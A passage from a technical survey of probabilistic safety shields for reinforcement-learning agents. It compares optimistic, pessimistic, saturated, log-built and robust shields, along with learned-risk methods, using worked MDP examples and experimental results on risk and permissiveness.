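The filter is safe but can leave much of the risk budget unused. Goodall and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.5 in which the agent moves to s1 with probability 0.1 and to s2 with probability 0.9. In s1, it can earn 2 by taking an action that is certain to fail or 0 by taking a safe one. In s2, it can earn 1 safely. The best plan takes the unsafe action in s1, which adds only 0.1 to the total risk, and earns 1.1 on average. The automatic rule gives s1 a budget of 0.5 and blocks that action, so the agent earns only 0.9 on average.

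If s2 also offers a fatal action worth 1,000, the best plan is instead to take no risk in s1, assign a budget of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 to s2 and take the fatal action there with that probability. The best division of risk therefore depends on the rewards, which a safety-only filter does not take into account.

Goodall and colleagues also mention a simpler method, which fixes in advance a decreasing series of limits that add up to at most θ. An action at step t passes if its minimal risk is at most the limit for that step. This method counts unavoidable risk repeatedly. In the three-state chain, even the careful actions have a minimal risk of 0.1 at each of the three steps, so the limits would have to add up to at least 0.3 to allow them. With θ = 0.2, no series allows the careful actions at all three steps, although an agent that is always careful has a total risk of only 0.1.

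### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

For agents that do not declare a budget, Heck and colleagues propose two shields that each keep one of the strong guarantees. Both calculate the risk of the current history exactly but have to assume how the agent would have behaved on the branches that did not occur. The optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour, and the pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous.

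The optimistic shield uses the incurred risk, which measures how much the agent's choices have added to the minimal risk:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(h_k) · (P_min(s_k, d_k) − P_min(s_k))

The sum runs over the steps k of the current history, including the proposed choice. Here d_k is the choice in state s_k, and P_min(s_k, d_k) is the average minimal risk of its actions. Pr(h_k) is the probability of the history up to s_k, given the agent's choices. The shield allows the proposed choice if the incurred risk is at most θ − P_min(s0). Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

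The pessimistic shield works the other way round. Let P_max be the risk when the agent behaves as dangerously as possible. The incurred safety measures how far the agent's choices have reduced this risk:

incurred safety = Σ Pr(h_k) · (P_max(s_k) − P_max(s_k, d_k))

This shield allows the proposed choice if the incurred safety is at least P_max(s0) − θ. The safest actions are always available as well.

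Heck and colleagues calculate both quantities for the three-state chain with θ = 0.2. The minimal risk is 0.1 in every state, and the highest possible risks are 0.271 in s0, 0.19 in s1 and 0.1 in s2. Suppose the agent proposes to take the risky action in s0 with probability 0.5:

| Shield | Calculation | Result | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 | 0.045 | at most 0.1 | allow |
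| Pessimistic | 0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) | 0.0405 | at least 0.071 | block |

The optimistic shield then allows the risky action in s1 after either first action. If the first action was risky, the agent reaches s1 with probability 0.45, and taking the risky action there brings the incurred risk to 0.0855. If the first action was careful, the agent reaches s1 with probability 0.5, and the risky action brings the incurred risk to 0.09. Both incurred risks are below 0.1 because each history includes only its own part of the additional risk, but the policy as a whole adds 0.1305 to the minimal risk and fails with probability 0.2305.

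The excess can be much larger. Suppose θ = 0.01 and the agent reaches one of 100 equally likely states, each with a fatal action it can choose. The fatal action has an incurred risk of 0.01 in every state, so the optimistic shield always allows it, and an agent that always takes it is certain to fail.

### What the two shields guarantee

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive. A policy's total risk above the minimum is the sum of its additions in all possible histories. None of these additions is negative, so the additions along any one history cannot exceed the total. If the policy is within the limit, no history can exceed the shield's margin.

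The optimistic shield replaces strong safety with a weaker guarantee that, after every history, some safe policy could have made the same choices so far. Heck and colleagues compare this to treating the policy as innocent until proven guilty.

The pessimistic shield reverses these guarantees. Once the incurred safety in any one history reaches the required level, the total risk is within θ even if the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in every other history. If no history reaches that level, the shield permits only the safest actions. The resulting policy is safe in both cases. The shield is also permissive in a weak sense, because it interferes only when the agent's choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy.

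This weak guarantee still allows very strict shields. In the five-state example, the pessimistic shield blocks every reckless action, even one the agent proposes with small probability, because the incurred safety must reach 0.5 and in either state only a fully careful choice achieves this.

Heck and colleagues show that the δ-shield, which compares each action's minimal risk with that of the safest action, has neither of the weak guarantees. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2, a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 0.3, although no policy that starts with this action can meet a limit of 0.2. If the safest action has no risk, the same shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.1, even if every policy in the MDP is within the limit.

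### Saturated shields

A designer who requires strong safety can still seek as much permissiveness as possible. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing one more policy would force it to allow an unsafe one. The five-state example has infinitely many saturated shields, because for any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the reckless action with probability up to p in s1 and up to 1 − p in s2. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

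None of these shields is more permissive than all the others. With p = 1, the agent can be reckless in s1 but never in s2, and with p = 0 the reverse holds. Choosing p = 0.5 treats both states equally but rules out both of the deterministic policies that take a reckless action. The safety requirement alone does not determine which safe behaviour to keep, so the designer has to choose.

A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that the safest policy can meet. Heck and colleagues prove this by considering increasingly permissive safe shields. If their union allowed an unsafe policy, its risk would exceed θ within finitely many steps, and one of the shields would already allow all of the policy's choices up to that point. That shield would then be unsafe, a contradiction. The proof uses the axiom of choice, except in MDPs without loops, and does not show how to compute the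 shield.

### Building a shield from logged behaviour

To obtain a usable shield, Heck and colleagues start from the choices that an agent actually proposes. The input is a log of histories, each with the choice that the agent proposed next. The construction has four steps:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log and add its choice to the allowed ones, along with the earlier choices in the same history.
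3. Calculate the highest total risk of any policy that the enlarged shield allows.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most θ. Otherwise, discard it and continue with the next entry.

Step 3 works backwards through the recorded histories. After each one, it takes the highest risk among the allowed choices, or the minimal risk where the log contains nothing further. The result covers every policy the shield allows, including mixtures.

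In the three-state chain with θ = 0.2, suppose the log first contains a risky action in s0. The worst allowed policy then has a risk of 0.19, so the shield keeps that action. A second risky action in s1 would raise the risk to 0.271, so the shield rejects it. A risky action in s1 after a careful one in s0 also has a total risk of 0.19, and the shield accepts it.

In the five-state example, the order of the log determines which reckless action the shield keeps. If the reckless action in s1 comes first, the worst-case risk rises to 0.5, and the shield must later reject the reckless action in s2. If the order is reversed, the shield keeps the action in s2 instead. An unimportant early entry can therefore use up risk that a more useful later entry needs. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log with another shield first.

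Every shield in this process is safe. For each entry in the log, the final decision provably matches that of some saturated shield. As the log grows, the process approaches a saturated shield, but it may not reach one in finite time.

### Updating between episodes

The same construction works while the agent is running. In the first episode, the online shield permits only the safest actions and records what the agent proposes. After the episode, it adds the proposed choices that keep the worst-case risk within θ, and the new shield applies to the next episode. A risky choice is unavailable the first time the agent proposes it but may be available in a later episode.

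Updating the shield immediately can make the agent unsafe, even though each new shield is safe on its own. In the five-state example, suppose the agent proposes the reckless action wherever it goes. Whether the agent arrives in s1 or s2, the updated shield allows the action there because it still blocks the reckless action in the other state. The agent therefore fails in both cases, and the total risk in that episode is 1.

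The calculation behind each update is correct for a shield that stays the same in both branches. When the update happens during the episode, the shield depends on which branch the episode has already taken. An update between episodes fixes the allowed choices in s1 and s2 before the random transition to one of them, so the total risk of the next episode is at most θ.

### The power-management experiment

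Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four environments. One is a power-management task in which an agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. The others are a slippery corridor with a pit and two drone-delivery grids. In each, they used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chooses at random. They tested each pair of agent and environment at three thresholds, for a total of 36 combinations.

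The offline shield was based on a million steps of the agent's behaviour. The additive δ-shield allows a fixed amount of risk above the minimum at each step. For the greedy agent in the power-management task, the results were as follows, with the share of choices that each shield allowed in brackets:

| Shield | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.05 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0 (77.1%) | 0 (77.1%) | 0 (77.1%) |
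| Additive δ-shield | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
| Online | 0.010 (79.0%) | 0.047 (83.9%) | 0.062 (87.0%) |
| Offline | 0.010 (79.2%) | 0.050 (84.8%) | 0.097 (90.8%) |

The greedy agent also has a risk of 0.479 without a shield. The additive δ-shield never blocked its choices, so each one stayed within the permitted amount, but the total risk rose to almost 48 times the strictest limit.

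The comparison makes the online shield look somewhat better than it is. Its risks come from simulated 50-step episodes, while the other three have exactly calculated risks. The optimistic shield, which also allowed every choice of this agent, had a simulated risk of only about 0.165. The online shield reduced this to between 0.010 and 0.062. The offline figures do not have this problem and are within every limit.

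### Safety and permissiveness in the other environments

Across all 36 combinations, the additive δ-shield exceeded the limit 12 times. The online and offline shields never did. The table gives the results for the greedy agent in the other three environments with θ = 0.2, again with the share of allowed choices in brackets:

| Environment | Risk without shield | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
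|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0.125 (73.5%) | 0.125 (93.6%) | 0.125 (96.8%) |
| Small drone grid | 0.240 | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (53.8%) | 0.200 (65.6%) |
| Large drone grid | 0.912 | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.197 (73.3%) | 0.200 (74.3%) |

In the large drone grid, the additive δ-shield was both safer and more permissive than the offline shield. So it can work well in a particular case, but the designer has to check the total risk separately for each agent.

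The optimistic and pessimistic shields had little practical use. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as the shield that permits only the safest actions. In the corridor, the optimistic shield never blocked the random agent, which failed about 73% of the time even with a limit of 0.05.

The constructed shields can also interfere with agents that are already safe. In the small drone grid, the timid agent has a risk of 0.014 without a shield, which is below the limit of θ = 0.2, but the offline shield blocked 14.5% of its choices. Allowing all of the agent's choices would have been safe, so the blocked ones must belong to histories that were missing from the log. The random agent's histories in the same grid rarely repeat, and for this agent the offline shield was no more permissive than one that allows only the safest actions.

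In most cases, permissiveness was close to its final level after about 40,000 logged steps, but the greedy agent in the small drone grid needed more.

### Speed and memory

Calculating the minimal risks took less than a second in every environment, including the large drone grid with about 87,000 states. The constructed shields take longer to consult because they solve a small linear program to check whether a proposed mixture lies between allowed choices. In the small drone grid, the shield that permits only the safest actions handled about 2,700 queries per second, including simulation time. The offline shield handled 1,600 and the online shield 700.

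Longer episodes slow the online shield down. In the same grid, it processed 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes, though each query still took less than 4 milliseconds on average.

The constructed shields needed up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most 14 for the simpler ones. Memory use depends more on the number of recorded histories than on the size of the environment. The offline shield used 391 megabytes for the power-management task, which has 797 states, but only 126 for the large drone grid.

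### Shields without memory

A shield that depends only on the current state needs less storage and learns faster, because one logged choice applies to every history that ends in that state. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes a related idea, the "multi-strategy", which allows several actions in a state and is sound if every strategy that follows it meets the requirement. The aim is to allow as many actions as possible. Heck and colleagues point out that this earlier work optimises an overall permissiveness score, which is NP-hard, whereas their method starts from the agent's own behaviour.

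The memoryless shield is built the same way as the offline shield and is also safe. In the drone grids, it was much less permissive than the offline shield for the greedy agent. With θ = 0.2, it allowed 23.9% of the choices in the small grid, compared with 65.6% for the offline shield. In the large grid, it allowed 16.0%, compared with 74.3% for the offline shield. The shield that permits only the safest actions also allowed 16.0% there.

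Memory mattered less in the power-management task. With θ = 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed 92.4% of the greedy agent's choices, slightly more than the offline shield, and used 26.5 megabytes instead of 391. The memoryless shield also allowed every choice of the random agent, whose risk of 0.131 was already within the limit, while the offline shield allowed 84.1%. Heck and colleagues suggest a compromise, a shield that remembers only the last few steps.

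Other recent shields use no memory but provide a weaker guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues use a horizon-bounded threshold and acknowledge that the agent may still reach a state where no action meets it. In such a state, their shield allows only actions whose risk is close to that of the safest action.

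## Learning the probabilities instead of knowing them

The budget shield and the shields of Heck and colleagues calculate minimal risks from exact transition probabilities. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to estimate these probabilities or the risks themselves from experience. A safety guarantee then holds only if it accounts for errors in those estimates.

### Where the errors come from

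Sampling noise matters most for actions close to the threshold. Suppose θ = 0.1 and an action fails with probability 0.12. If the agent has tried the action 100 times and compares the observed failure rate with θ, the action has about a one-third chance of passing. After 1,000 tries, the chance falls to about 3%. Having several actions to choose from makes the problem worse, because the agent picks from those that passed. If ten rewarding actions all have a risk of 0.12 and the agent has tried each 100 times, the probability that at least one passes is 0.98.

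An estimate can also describe a policy that the agent no longer follows. Suppose the agent in the two-state example trains a critic, a learned function that predicts future reward or cost, while it always takes R. After a switch to "always L", the critic's estimate of 0.824 for L is too low, and more data from the old policy would not correct it.

Discounting future risk causes an error that more data can't remove. Many learning methods discount it because this makes their updates converge. With a discount factor of 0.95, a certain failure 100 steps away counts as a risk of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. An action that makes failure certain can therefore satisfy a risk threshold of 0.05 if the failure is at least 59 steps away.

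Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) had to deal with both outdated estimates and discounting in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, RESPO, learns an estimate p(s) of the probability that even the safest policy will violate a constraint after state s. The target for p(s) is 1 in unsafe states and γ p(s') elsewhere, where s' is the next observed state, so the estimate understates the probability of distant failures. Training gives more weight to reward where p is low and to avoiding violations where it is high. The estimate must be updated more slowly than the policy, since otherwise it tracks the current policy instead of the safest one. When they updated it faster or slower than intended, the agent became too cautious and earned less reward. They prove that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy, but leave limits on violations during training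 to future work.

### How a small error grows

Suppose each step of a route offers a careful action with no risk and a fast action that fails with probability 0.015. The agent estimates the risk of the fast action as 0.010, so its error is ε = 0.005. If it takes the fast action k times in a row, the error in the total risk is much larger:

| Fast actions k | Estimated total risk | True total risk | Error |
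|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 0.261 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.530 | 0.135 |

The error after k steps is at most kε, because the agent faces the overlooked risk at most k times. The error grows almost in proportion to k at first and then more slowly, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

If the limit on total risk is 0.1, the estimate permits ten fast actions, which have a true total risk of 0.140. The agent can protect itself by adding a confidence margin to its estimate. With a margin of 0.005, it plans as if each fast action failed with probability 0.015, which permits only six, with a total risk of 0.087. If the original estimate was right, the agent gives up four fast actions unnecessarily. A margin above 0.09 permits no fast actions.

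A margin also narrows the set of allowed actions in a single state. In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, the minimal risks in s1 are 0.824 for L and 0.588 for R. Even if the agent estimates both correctly, a margin above 0.026 blocks L, and one above 0.262 also blocks R. The margin can shrink as the agent collects more data, but only slowly. For an action that fails 1% of the time, reaching a margin of 0.005 at 95% confidence takes about 1,500 tries, and halving that margin takes about four times as many.

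### Shields for every plausible environment

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies the margin to the transition probabilities. The method replaces each probability with an interval and assumes that an adversary picks the worst values within the intervals. The agent declares budgets as it does with known probabilities, but the expected new budget must stay within the current one whatever the adversary picks. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the total risk stays within θ.

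The standard Clopper-Pearson method computes each interval from how often the outcome occurred. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, the designer divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, where every transition might be possible, has 40,000 intervals, so each can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If an action has never led to a certain unsafe state in 1,000 tries, the interval for that transition still extends to 0.014. If it still hasn't after 10,000 tries, the interval extends to 0.0014.

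The next table shows the method applied to the two-state example with θ = 0.85 and an overall confidence of 0.95, assuming that the observed frequencies match the true probabilities. The numbers of tries are approximate and apply to L, R and the only action in s2.

| Tries per action | Intervals | Worst-case minimal risk from s1 | Highest permitted probability of L on the first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
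| 40 | ±0.20 | 0.909 | no shield exists |
| 150 | ±0.10 | 0.769 | 0.53 |
| 590 | ±0.05 | 0.683 | 0.86 |
| 3,700 | ±0.02 | 0.627 | 1 |
| probabilities known | none | 0.588 | 1 |

After 40 tries, the designer cannot build a shield, even though the true risk of always taking R is only 0.588. After 3,700 tries, the agent may take L with probability 1 on its first visit, as it could if it knew the probabilities.

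Counting alone can never prove that a transition is impossible. The designer therefore has to know either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. In the second case, the agent collects data until the probability left for unseen outcomes is below that minimum.

The guarantee depends on both the confidence that the intervals are correct and the limit on the risk of failure. With probability 0.95, the intervals contain the true probabilities, and every policy that the shield accepts is within the limit, both during and after training. Otherwise there is no guarantee, so with a risk limit of 0.01, the overall probability of failure in an episode could be as high as about 0.06. A strict limit is of little use unless the confidence is similarly high.

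Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward the agent loses by using intervals. The bound contains a term of the form Tη / (κ + Tη), where η measures how far the learned probabilities can be from the true ones, T is a number of steps, and κ is how far below the limit some policy stays even in the worst case. Small errors add up over time, as in the example with fast actions. With a discount factor of 0.95, κ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 57% of the largest possible difference in reward between two policies, even without the other error terms. Reducing η to 0.0001 lowers this to 15%, but takes roughly 100 times as many samples.

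The experiments covered two versions each of the media streaming, colour bomb and Pac-Man tasks, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when there were few samples. The robust shields met the limit wherever they could be constructed, and their rewards approached those of a shield with known probabilities as the number of samples grew. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the robust shields could not be constructed from small samples.

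The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. A policy with a 0.05 risk of failure per episode would get through all 15 without failing 46% of the time. The method also needs a simulator or earlier data, because the dangerous actions have to be tried before the shield exists.

### Starting from a known safe action

Mazumdar and colleagues avoided this requirement in 2024. Their agent must keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state before the goal below a limit p, a property they call p-safety. They assume that for each state from which the agent could reach an unsafe state in one step, it already knows an action with no immediate risk. It can use these actions while it learns about the others.

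*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) relaxes this assumption. If no episode lasts more than T steps, the known action may have an immediate risk of up to p/T. Over T steps, these risks add up to at most p, so the agent has a safe policy to start from. For example, with p = 0.5 and T = 5, each step may have a risk of up to 0.1. The 2026 version also allows episodes to continue after a failure.

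Before each episode, the agent updates its estimates and solves a linear program for the best policy. It may assume the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, which makes it optimistic about reward. But it is pessimistic about risk, adding three times the statistical error bound to each action's estimated immediate risk. If no policy meets this stricter constraint, the agent follows its safe starting policy. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is within the limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designer chooses δ. The constraint covers the total risk from the start, so individually acceptable risks cannot add up to more than p.

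This safety margin is very wide. The paper's test problem has five states and δ = 0.01. With 100,000 planned episodes, an action with two possible outcomes, of probability 0.8 and 0.2, gets a margin of about 2.0 after 1,000 tries and 0.34 after 10,000. A margin of 2.0 is larger than any probability, so the agent keeps to its starting policy for thousands of episodes. That policy is far safer than necessary. The limit on risk is 0.5, and the paper reports a risk of 0.116 for this policy, though its transition probabilities give 0.087.

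Once the linear program has a solution, small changes in the estimates can make the agent switch to a very different policy, because the solution tends to lie at a corner of the permitted region and a slight shift can make another corner better. The 2026 paper adds a bonus for spreading choices over several actions, so that the policy changes smoothly. In five runs, both versions kept their average risk below the limit in every episode, and the smoother version lost less reward.

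For both versions, the total reward lost over K episodes grows roughly as the square root of K, so the average loss per episode approaches 0. The proofs require a maximum episode length, which is stronger than requiring episodes to end with probability 1. The two-state example satisfies only the weaker condition, because the agent can return to s1 any number of times.

### Updating the shield during training

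In Brorholt and colleagues' method, the agent is given the possible transitions but has to learn their probabilities as it goes. It needs neither a known safe action nor a simulator that can start in any state. By default, it recalculates its intervals and its shield every 1,000 episodes, using a horizon-bounded threshold of 0.05 over 100 steps. The shield is memoryless, so it does not account for past risk.

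The designer has to decide which value in a risk interval the shield should compare with the threshold. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. A robust shield can block a safe action just because it is unfamiliar, and the agent then never collects the data that would show the action to be safe.

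To escape this trap, the agent picks a random action in 5% of its steps, ignoring the shield. An episode of 100 steps has five such steps on average, and almost every episode has at least one, so the shield cannot guarantee safety during training. When random actions also had to pass the shield, the agent stopped exploring once it had found an acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

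The length of the horizon was crucial in two environments. In one, called "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into an unsafe state, and then follows its choice for 100 steps. In the other, called "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions:

| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: risk | Gravity: reward | Gravity: risk |
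|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, the final policy for the gravity environment failed 99.2% of the time. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it had a risk of 4.5% and a reward of 19.86. With the learned shield, it was about as safe at a horizon of 100 but earned less than half the reward.

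A robust shield did not always lead to a safer policy. In an environment where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, the final policy had a risk of 8.3%, although the threshold for each action was 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers a lot of data about it. That route then looks safer than less familiar ones, even if one of them is better, so the shield keeps the agent on it. Updating the shield more often made this worse, and the risk was 12.9% when the agent updated it every 250 episodes.

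These results use intervals that approach the true probabilities but have no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tested guaranteed intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The inequality gives the same width for rare and common events. With 1,000 tries, no failures and an error probability of 0.001, it gives an upper limit of 0.062 on the risk, while the Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.008.

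### Estimating risk without a model

*ProSh* trains a backup critic instead of estimating transition probabilities. The critic predicts the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after each action, so its target does not change with the agent's main policy. The agent also trains a backup policy that takes the safest action according to this critic. The agent has a budget for its expected future cost. If its proposed choice would exceed the budget, the shield mixes that choice with the backup action until the average expected cost is within the budget.

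The safety guarantee depends on Δ, the critic's largest error over all states and actions. Costs are discounted by a factor γ, and *ProSh* proves that the expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus 2Δ / (1 − γ). The critic's error thus adds up over about 1 / (1 − γ) steps. A higher discount factor captures distant failures better, but weakens the guarantee:

| Discount factor γ | Weight of a certain failure 100 steps away | Possible excess cost if Δ = 0.001 |
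|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 2 |

If entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1, an excess of 2 makes the guarantee useless. With γ = 0.99, the critic would need an error of at most 0.00005 to keep the excess below 0.01. The agent cannot measure Δ directly. The error converges to zero if the critic stores a separate value for each state-action pair and the agent explores enough, but for neural networks this requires further assumptions.

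The bound on cost also holds in environments with random outcomes, but *ProSh* proves only for deterministic environments that the agent can approach the best safe policy. The difference arises because the agent sets a budget for each action, and the method then gives every possible next state its estimated minimal cost plus the same share of unused budget. Without the next-state probabilities, the agent cannot check an unequal division. As in the example of Goodall and colleagues, an equal division can leave risk unused where it would bring the most reward. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one next state, so the budget does not have to be divided.

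The experiments limited total cost to 5 or 10 in six simulated robot tasks, so they did not test a limit on the probability of failure. Over three training runs, the agent always stayed within the limit in both speed-control tasks. In two tasks where it had to circle inside a boundary, it stayed within the limit after a short initial period. In the two tasks with a goal and obstacles, its cost sometimes exceeded the limit. Of the five competing methods, only PPO-Saute was consistently safe, and it usually earned less reward.

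### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Discounting is unnecessary if the agent evaluates its behaviour over only a limited number of steps at a time. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do this with options, ready-made behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. A critic learns the probability that the agent completes an option safely. If every option ends within N steps, this probability is the only solution of its recursive equation, and exact updates reach it after at most N rounds.

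The safety of an option does not depend on which options the agent chooses later. The critic can therefore learn from data collected under any policy and doesn't become outdated when the agent improves. It still needs the probability that each step is safe, which comes from logical rules and sensor readings. Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise.

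The paper's shield makes dangerous options less likely but blocks them only if they are certain to be unsafe. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's probability of being safe, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 probability of choosing an option that is safe half the time, and a 0.1 probability of choosing one that is completely safe. After reweighting, it still chooses the dangerous option with probability 0.82, and the agent's risk falls only from 0.45 to 0.41. The paper doesn't prove a limit on total risk, and the risks of successive options can still add up.

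The experiments took place in a simulated town where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever it chose, so it could not always stop in time. The option shield reduced violations on this map, compared with a shield that evaluated one step at a time, by 98% with a critic trained in advance and by 75% with one trained alongside the policy. The 75% figure is the fairer comparison, because training the critic in advance requires a separate phase of data collection. On a larger map, the one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

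### Uncertainty about the whole world model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider an agent that may not even know which kind of model is right. Their method starts with a set of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as data arrives. Every theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Averaging these predictions could hide a danger that appears only in the correct theory, so the method uses the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

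They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this is an upper bound on the true probability of harm at all time steps simultaneously. The proof requires the correct theory to be in the collection and have a positive initial probability. The method may discard a theory only if the theory's current probability, divided by the total for that theory and all more credible ones, falls below a cutoff α. The cutoff must be smaller than δ times the initial probability of the correct theory.

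The result bounds each action's probability of harm separately but does not limit the total risk over an episode, which can grow as actions are repeated. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of a fatal outcome, dies with probability 0.93. In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a threshold of 0.1 per action, explosions were common even for a filter that used the true probabilities.

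The guaranteed bound can also be far too cautious. The experiment had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs a cutoff below 0.00005. The filter rejected almost every action when the cutoff was close to 0 and allowed frequent explosions when it was close to 1. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution and errors in the learned probabilities among the open problems.

A designer could define harm as ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent follows a fixed policy after the action. The bound would then cover the action's long-term risk, but the risks allowed for each action could still add up, as they can with a minimal-risk threshold.
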